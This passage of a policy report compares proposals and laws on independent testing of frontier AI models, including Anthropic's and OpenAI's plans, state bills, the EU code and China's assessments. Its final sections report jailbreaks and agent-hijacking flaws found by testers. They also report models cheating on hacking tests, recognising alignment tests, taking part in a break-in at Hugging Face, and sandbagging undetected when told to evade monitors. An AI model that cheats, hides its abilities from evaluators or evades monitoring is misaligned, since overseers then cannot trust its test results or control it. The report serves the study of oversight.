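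Anthropic also limits the blocking power, which it presents as a range of options rather than a single recommendation. An agency could act only if the required reports or evaluations were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk. The remedies would run from fines to a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the fault. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already on sale. Policymakers could require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies, with faster procedures for emergencies.

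These limits are meant to keep officials from using a vague standard to punish a company for unrelated reasons, which Anthropic has some cause to fear after its disputes with the administration. But if a government laboratory finds a danger that the company and its evaluator both missed, the agency could not use that finding to stop the model.

### From the framework to a bill, and beyond it

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the draft represented the proposals in its June framework. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would register with the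 Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to it or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. The draft would also have displaced the California and New York laws and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

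The sharpest criticism, judged by Anthropic's own framework, concerns state law. The framework said Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as its "strongest measures", and a system of self-certified evaluators doesn't meet that condition. But Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, automated research and models that escape containment.

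Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied within days. He said Anthropic would revise the wording on state law, and that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the court procedure to the way the government deals with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected the comparison because a mistake with a frontier model may be permanent. He would let the government stop the model first and argue in court afterwards, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would. That order is better when the harm can't be undone, provided the company gets a quick hearing. A wrongful delay costs the developer money, but strangers could copy a model's weights during a week spent persuading a judge.

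Amodei had already gone beyond the framework in a September 2026 essay that called for slower development. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Cimino explained that some of those ideas were too new to turn into legislative language. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for a law.

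1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks from the start of training or internal use, not only before a commercial release.
2. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as examiners do in large banks.
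4. A "speed limit" would slow the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.
5. An agency would stop models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

The power over training runs goes well beyond the June framework, which dealt with deployment. Parekh calls the second and fifth principles together "something close to a license to train". Amodei still opposes a general pause, and wants the agency to follow a defined procedure so that it can't act arbitrarily or in secret. On state law, he now says that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the draft his company was circulating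 six weeks earlier.

| | OpenAI blueprint, June 2026 | Anthropic framework, June 2026 | Anthropic draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, with certified private assessors at intervals | The developer, with an independent evaluator reviewing its work | Evaluators that certify themselves | Government agencies or third parties they license |
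| When | Before public release, once CAISI is ready | At regular intervals | At regular intervals | Risk assessment from the start of training or internal use |
| Veto | None | Options that include a ban on further releases | Only by court order | Over releases and training runs |
| Deadline | Set by statute; the developer may launch if CAISI misses it | First evaluation within six months of the law | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
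| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong | Overridden | States may go further in most areas |

Neither of the two June documents would clearly have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside a test and physically hurt nobody. OpenAI's incident reports would cover deployed models, and Anthropic's framework, like California's law, would count a loss of control only if it caused death or injury.

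### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

The other large companies have published less detailed proposals, and most of the evidence of their views comes from what they have signed or opposed.

Microsoft made the clearest early case for a permit system when its president, Brad Smith, proposed government licences in May 2023 for highly capable models and the data centres that run them. He defended the idea before Blumenthal's subcommittee that September. In a June 2023 submission to the Commerce Department, Google instead asked for existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields, with technical help from NIST, rather than a new "Department of AI". Google and Meta both objected to S.B. 1047 in 2024, while Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass it.

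The companies divided again in July 2025 over the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but its safety chapter commits signatories to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

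Nvidia differs from the other companies because it earns most of its money by selling them chips, and its best-known campaigns in Washington have concerned export controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Huang thought developers should make AI safe by working in the open, where others can examine it, instead of asking the public to trust work done in private. This is an argument for outside scrutiny, but not for a legally required test before release.

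The White House Accord of September 2026 is the closest the frontier developers have come to a common position. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories promised. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the other three layers. At the signing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke about the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

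The accord says only that legislation may eventually make sense, and Trump called the accord morally binding. Signing it therefore doesn't commit Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia to supporting a testing mandate. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has gone further in public by backing Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Axios reported. Microsoft is not among the six signatories, although it has had a testing agreement with CAISI since May.

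### What the companies have done

Anthropic began carrying out one of its proposals before any law required it. On 15 October 2026 it announced that METR staff would work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic said it was also in early discussions with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

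In the first result, in November, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and to describe what kind of evidence was missing, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In June Anthropic had proposed a higher standard for its own risk reports, under which an outsider should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information.

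OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

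Amodei's comparison with bank supervision fits neither arrangement very well. A bank examiner works for the government, doesn't need the bank's permission to enter, and belongs to an agency that can order changes. METR and the others have no such authority. Their access matters mainly because it lets outsiders see internal models months before launch, which neither company's system card would do.

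Both companies also say they have slowed down voluntarily. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment work. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a model that advances the frontier to improve later ones, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for everyone. According to Parekh, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either delay changed, because the companies' original schedules are secret.

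AI companies, executives and investors have funded opposing political groups. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. It first targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his support personally, not on OpenAI's behalf, but it fits awkwardly with a blueprint that praised the same law ten months later. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees, which support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

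## Which requirements have become law

Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Legislators in at least five states have proposed requiring large developers to bring in outside reviewers, but only Illinois has enacted such a requirement. Its auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, not what its models can do. The European Union asks for outside model tests through a voluntary code. China requires a test before launch, but it mainly covers a chatbot's answers on politics and other sensitive subjects.

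### California and New York drop the clause

S.B. 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, but the attorney general could have sued if they got it wrong. In his veto message, Newsom addressed the bill's scope, not its audits, warning that smaller models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered (quoted by CSIS).

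The experts Governor Newsom convened recommended third-party evaluation in June 2025. Legislators added a requirement to hire evaluators to S.B. 53 but dropped it before the final vote in September. CSIS attributes the removal to industry opposition.

New York's RAISE Act followed the same course. Its first version required outside evaluation, and that requirement met what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". An earlier text also required developers to hold back high-risk models. The final law includes neither requirement. CSIS suggests that S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states' bills moving quickly towards the same terms once California had settled on disclosure.

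New York has since chosen to do some testing itself. On 10 November 2026 Governor Hochul announced a state centre that will test frontier systems independently, do research and train specialists (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). More than 80 scientists will take part (Fingerlakes1.com, *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026), using computing power from Empire AI, a state initiative (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). The centre could give the state technical staff that California lacks. But the RAISE Act doesn't oblige developers to hand over unreleased models, so the centre, like CAISI, will need their consent to test models before release.

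California may try again. News From The States reported in October 2026 that the state wants mandatory AI audits, though its lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

### Why the audit survived in Illinois

Illinois's S.B. 315 had been idle for about a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

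The audit clause drew opposition here too, from the industry coalition TechNet. It told a committee that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*). Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the audits, found a growing number of small specialist firms as well as the large international accounting firms, and were "comfortable keeping it in the bill".

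The bigger change from 2025 was that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Companies that must obey several states' laws benefit when those laws match, and Capitol News Illinois reported that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to work towards a "de facto" national standard. Legislators also made concessions by moving the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, defining the auditor's qualifications more clearly, adding protection for confidential information and ruling out lawsuits by private citizens.

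The resulting law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same large developers as S.B. 53. Each must hire an auditor every year, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. Under the California and New York laws, nobody outside the company routinely compares the unredacted versions with the published ones. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

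The auditor mostly checks whether a company kept its own promises. If a company promises in its safety framework that outside biologists will test every major model, then releases four models but has only three tested, the auditor should report a deviation. If the framework says the company "may" consult outside biologists, the company could have none of the four tested and still pass. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says some frameworks already contain such wording. It calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor doesn't evaluate a model's capability or the adequacy of its safeguards. The center still expects the law to encourage more firms to develop auditing expertise.

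TechNet's complaint about standards is also partly justified. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for AI safety frameworks, so the first auditors will have to decide for themselves what substantial compliance means.

The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state can't use an audit as grounds to block a model. The Act's one condition on release is that, from 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file and the fee paid. This is a registration rule, and the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

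Michigan's H.B. 4668 would also require developers to hire outside auditors, but CSIS found the bill far from approval and thought the audit clause might be dropped, as California's was. CSIS also reports that Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions of the independent verification organization (IVO) model, though Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as unique in requiring an independent audit of large frontier developers.

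### Massachusetts and the 120-day evaluation

The Massachusetts Senate has gone further than any state that has legislated so far. An earlier bill, S. 2630, followed California and left outside evaluation optional. In July 2026 the Senate put a frontier AI chapter into a large economic development bill, and on 23 July a floor amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added two separate duties to that chapter.

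The first is an annual compliance audit, worded almost the same as the Illinois one. The second is an independent evaluation of the developer's models for each type of catastrophic risk, at least every 120 days. The evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones, and could question the developer about them. They would examine the models' capabilities, safeguards, and ability to automate AI research. They would also review the risk report that the developer must publish at least every 180 days, state whether they disagree with it, and judge whether its redactions were appropriate. The evaluators' report would become public within 30 days of reaching the developer.

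The state could also rate evaluators and arrange pooled funding for them, as Anthropic's June framework suggested. Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). OpenAI opposes it and would rather have states copy Illinois. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sides with OpenAI.

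Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison overstates the Illinois audit, because a car inspector has to examine the car, while the Illinois auditor doesn't have to examine the model. OpenAI also argues that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks. But the Senate text doesn't require companies to wait for an evaluation before launching a model, and Ryan reports that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. Any delay would come from the staff time and computing power that evaluators need.

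A developer could launch a model between evaluations, as under Anthropic's framework. The model could be on sale for almost four months before the next evaluation was due, and the public might wait another month for the report.

The Massachusetts proposal to require independent AI evaluations may never become law. The House passed its version of the economic bill 148–2 on 8 July without any provisions on frontier AI. The Senate passed its version, with the AI rules in Section 164, shortly after midnight on 24 July. Six legislators have been negotiating since 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The talks could continue this long because new rules let lawmakers vote on such bills after the old July deadline (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). On 3 December the talks were still stuck, and the House's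 chief negotiator said legislators might not finish all 12 bills in conference. Any bill left unfinished lapses when the session ends on 5 January 2027.

Governor Maura Healey, who is trying to attract AI companies to the state, left the safeguards out of her original proposal. The negotiators would also need to revisit the dates. The Senate text starts the evaluations on 1 January 2027 for companies that already qualify, but gives the attorney general a year from the law's effective date to draw up the plan for setting evaluators' qualifications.

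### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including with adversarial attacks, but the developer may do all the testing itself. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

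The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as one way to show compliance. Signatories promise that both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators will test a model. A company may skip the outside test for a given risk if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 working days.

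Both exceptions are reasonable, but they could excuse many releases. Most new models are updates of older ones, and the developer first judges whether an update is similar enough. The second exception would excuse the most releases when evaluators are scarce, which is likely when several companies are launching at once. Even with these exceptions, the clause was contentious. CSIS reports that the industry thought the clause went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

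Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral joined the four large American developers in signing the whole code, but no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes the clause on outside evaluation. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If a developer's precautions fall short, the Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion,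 compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois.

Developers don't need the EU's permission to launch a model, but the EU has a form of veto once the model is on the European market. That may be too late for an open-weight model. But signatories to the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its launch, so the office should at least know what to investigate.

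### China

Of these jurisdictions, only China requires an official check before public launch. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its service with the authorities if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost every public chatbot.

The provider, or a firm it hires, does the assessment first, following a technical standard that China issued in 2024 and made a national standard in 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider samples its training data, then asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more. At least 90% of the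 answers must be acceptable. In a second test, the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

The provider sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials review the file and usually try the model themselves before passing the case to the national office. The process often takes months. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

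China's procedure comes closest to government approval, because officials can keep a service off the market over its test results. But the tests cover different dangers. A 90% pass mark may suit a content filter, but a filter that let through one in ten requests for help with a pathogen would be almost worthless. None of the five groups of risks includes a model deceiving its supervisors or escaping their control. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover internal deployment.

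| Measure | What outsiders check | When | Can the government stop a release? | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 1047 | Compliance | Every year | Only by suing over an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California, S.B. 53 | Nothing required; the developer discloses any outside role | By release | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing required; the developer discloses any outside role | By release | No | In force from 1 January 2027 |
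| Illinois, S.B. 315 | Compliance | Every year from 2028 | Not over an audit result | Signed in July 2026 |
| Massachusetts, Section 164 | Compliance and the models themselves | Compliance every year, models at least every 120 days | No | Passed by the Senate only; lapses on 5 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The model, if the Commission chooses to test it | Usually after release | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model | Fines possible since August 2026 |
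| EU Code of Practice | The model, with two exceptions | Before release | Not under the code itself | Voluntary |
| China, Interim Measures | The service's answers and training data | Before public launch | Yes | In force since August 2023 |

### The fight over preemption

A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Republicans in Congress tried this in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The administration then tried to discourage state AI laws in other ways. In July 2025 it proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further limits on funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light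 national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between states too heavily. Levi and colleagues point out that Pritzker signed the Illinois Act despite the administration's strong opposition.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress had enacted it on 1 January 2027, California's disclosure duties would have stopped after one year in force, New York's would have lost effect on the day they began, and Illinois's audits, due from 2028, could not have started before 2030. The draft would have replaced these state requirements with reviews by independent verification organizations, but only once the federal Center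 for AI Standards and Innovation had licensed some.

Supporters of preemption say that different rules in different states raise costs without making anyone safer. Fowler told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." This argument is weaker for frontier model laws than for AI laws in general, because the three state laws share most of their text and a company could write one safety framework for all of them. The differences that matter are the deadline for reporting incidents, where Illinois follows New York rather than California, and the Illinois audit. Massachusetts would add a much larger difference.

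Illinois also offers a compromise that doesn't require Congress to override state law. Its emergency management agency must publish a list of federal rules it accepts as equivalent, and developers can comply with Illinois law by following one of them. A federal rule qualifies only if it requires independent third-party audits, along with comparable incident reporting and protection against catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, with its annual audits and 72-hour incident reports, would probably qualify, but a federal law that only required disclosure would not. A broad federal preemption clause would make the list irrelevant by removing the state's power to legislate in this area.

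### Did the heavier versions fail?

Three American states require disclosure, and the American Enterprise Institute describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. One state requires a compliance audit. No state yet requires outsiders to test a frontier model, before or after release.

CSIS compared state proposals through June 2026 and concluded that the most burdensome had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. It also found that bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions as they advance. The record supports this for release vetoes and shutdown powers. S.B. 1047 failed, New York removed its rule against deploying high-risk models, and none of the newer bills CSIS examined required the ability to shut a model down.

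The finding applies less well to outside scrutiny. Illinois enacted the kind of audit that California and New York had dropped a year earlier, with no votes against it in the House. The Massachusetts proposal became stricter as it advanced, moving from optional evaluation in S. 2630 to compulsory evaluation every 120 days. S.B. 1047 also passed both chambers, so its failure shows more about one governor's judgement than about what legislators will accept. Five states are also a small sample, especially since their legislators copy from one another and hear from the same few companies.

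The companies' positions seem to explain the results better than how strict a bill is. The audit clause failed in 2025 amid industry opposition and passed in 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Massachusetts the two companies disagree, and the clause has stalled. This pattern comes from a handful of bills and can't show how a legislature would act after a serious accident. If the Massachusetts negotiators keep the evaluations, the state will have enacted a much stricter rule over OpenAI's objections, and this explanation will need revising.

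## Whether tests before release would catch the danger

Compulsory evaluations like those in the Massachusetts bill are worthwhile only if outsiders find dangers that developers miss, without raising too many false alarms. In the cases published in 2025 and 2026, outsiders often found serious flaws in developers' safeguards, sometimes within hours. Those cases are much weaker evidence that outsiders could recognise a model too dangerous to release. Most of the detailed accounts come from OpenAI, which chose what to publish.

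### Flaws that outsiders found in time

In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping to make biological weapons. The work continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on its own computer, and the August launch of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of the filters, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the internal model that looks for misuse. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some about gaps that let harmful material through without triggering any filter. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak (one trick that works on many forbidden requests) took sophisticated techniques and set off so many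 warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded.

Biologists attacked ChatGPT Agent too. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with relevant PhDs made 110 attempts, that 16 of those attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that OpenAI wrote fixes before launch.

GPT-5.6 was tested more heavily before release. Four private organisations attacked its safeguards for more than a month from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI dealt with everything they found before launch, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and its repairs cut the success rate of the best one from 10% to zero. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its hacking skill.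 The institute could read the exact policy wording and the misuse monitor's reasoning, so a criminal without that access would probably need much longer. OpenAI worked to repair the jailbreaks the institute reported and launched the model, although UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

Outside testers can't always confirm that a developer has fixed a problem. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to build a jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, that succeeded on every malicious hacking request the testers tried. A configuration problem then kept them from checking OpenAI's fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

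The outside testers mostly agreed with OpenAI about what the models could do. The security firm Irregular rated the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, as equal to or slightly above GPT-5.5's. METR (2026) concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, which was also OpenAI's view. This agreement is a useful check, but both sides considered the model acceptable, so it doesn't show that outside testers would catch a model whose abilities its developer had badly underestimated.

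### Flaws that testing missed

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but it found two serious flaws only when it attacked the released product. Its experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after more work they combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack succeeded about half the time, and in some circumstances it could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

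Security companies found more flaws after release. Aurascape (2025) reported one in ChatGPT Agent's temporary workspace to OpenAI on 4 August. Radware found that Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that had been on sale for months, could have exposed data from users' Gmail accounts. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI fixed that flaw by 3 September and that Radware saw no sign that attackers had used it.

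These flaws were in the software around the model, which OpenAI could repair on its own servers. For such faults, quick repair after release may matter more than a veto. The model's own behaviour is a harder problem, and the warnings before GPT-5.6's launch were easy to underrate. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by Sol, but Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in hacking tests, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15%. In one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its usual software.

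Within weeks of Sol's launch, some Sol agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Testers had noticed before the launch that Sol tended to cheat, but OpenAI built a test of how readily its models break into infrastructure only after the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Why the same model can pass or fail

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research found that in 16% of samples, Sol mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that Sol could have noticed less often, or its awareness could have become harder to see. Sol was also often wrong about a test's purpose, misunderstanding the aim in about 70% of samples in one Apollo assessment of whether a model hides its abilities.

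OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more serious difficulty. When OpenAI pushed Astra, Sol's successor, to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI has mostly seen this when it instructs the model to evade, and Astra did better than Sol overall on its alignment tests. But the finding means a low score can't rule out a dangerous ability if the model has a reason to hide it. METR noted that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid getting caught.

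Results also depend on how hard the testers try. If CAISI's experts had stopped a little earlier, they would have reported two bugs in ChatGPT Agent as harmless. UK AISI plots how far a model gets in a simulated attack on a company network against its token budget, the amount of text it may process, as The Decoder showed in its report on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts and Sol in seven of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, and with two successes the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%.

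The same test runs can produce very different scores depending on how evaluators count cheating. METR estimated Sol's time horizon, the length of software task it completes about half the time, in three ways. Counting attempts in which Sol cheated as failures gave 11.3 hours, excluding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. If a law had barred the release of any model above 40 hours, Sol would have passed under the first method, which METR normally uses, and failed under the other two. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust, and based its conclusion on other test scores and the long-term trend.

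Tests can also exaggerate a danger. The Decoder noted that UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. A model that breaks into them may therefore fail to break into a well-protected company's network.

A developer can add abilities to a model after the tests are over. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", agents that use Astra and run all the time. Tests of the original product would have revealed little about these agents. OpenAI published safety information about them, but a veto tied to the model's first release wouldn't have covered them. Changes to the surrounding software can also make a model safer. In a test it built after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's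 usual software and instructions.

### Can a test result carry legal weight?

A court reviewing a blocked release would want to know what the test measured and whether another tester would get the same answer. Methods for testing loss of control are missing, and Khan points out that the methods for testing hacking and biological and chemical weapons risks are unsettled too. OpenAI's June blueprint bases several legal duties on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

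Voluntary reports are also a poor basis for a legal decision because the developer can have the power to block some of the evaluator's conclusions. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A statute could fix this by giving evaluators the right to publish, or at least to report to the government.

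Jailbreaks are better legal evidence because anyone with access can repeat them. But a rule that blocked any model with a universal jailbreak would have stopped both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI considers it likely that every model has some. Lawmakers would have to set how much effort a safeguard must withstand and what the attackers may see, because six hours of work by experts who can read the filter's reasoning is a much harder test than six hours by people without that expertise or access.

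### What a veto would stop

Suppose developers submit 100 models, 5 of them dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would stop 4 dangerous models and miss 1, while blocking an average of 9.5 safe models. Only about 30% of the blocked models would be dangerous. About 1.2% of the models that pass would be dangerous, compared with 5% of those submitted.

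These rates are invented. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, where a stricter pass mark changes two.

| Assumption | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked | Share of blocked models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Only 1 model in 100 is dangerous | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 7% |
| 20 models in 100 are dangerous | 16 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
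| The test catches only 40% of dangerous models | 2 | 3 | 9.5 | 17% |
| The test wrongly flags only 2% of safe models | 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 68% |
| Stricter pass mark: catches 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 4.75 | 0.25 | 28.5 | 14% |

When dangerous models are rare, most alarms are false even if the test is fairly good. That may still be acceptable, because a company can appeal, repair the model or test it again. If each wrongful block costs $200 million, the 9.5 in the starting example cost $1.9 billion. The veto is worth this if each of the four dangerous models it blocks would have caused at least $475 million of harm, less than half the property damage that the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, the required harm rises to about $2.5 billion per model.

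A dangerous model is more likely to pass if its developer can keep resubmitting it without fixing it. If each test has an independent 20% chance of missing the danger, the model has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A veto over release therefore needs a rule that the developer must show what it changed before a new test.

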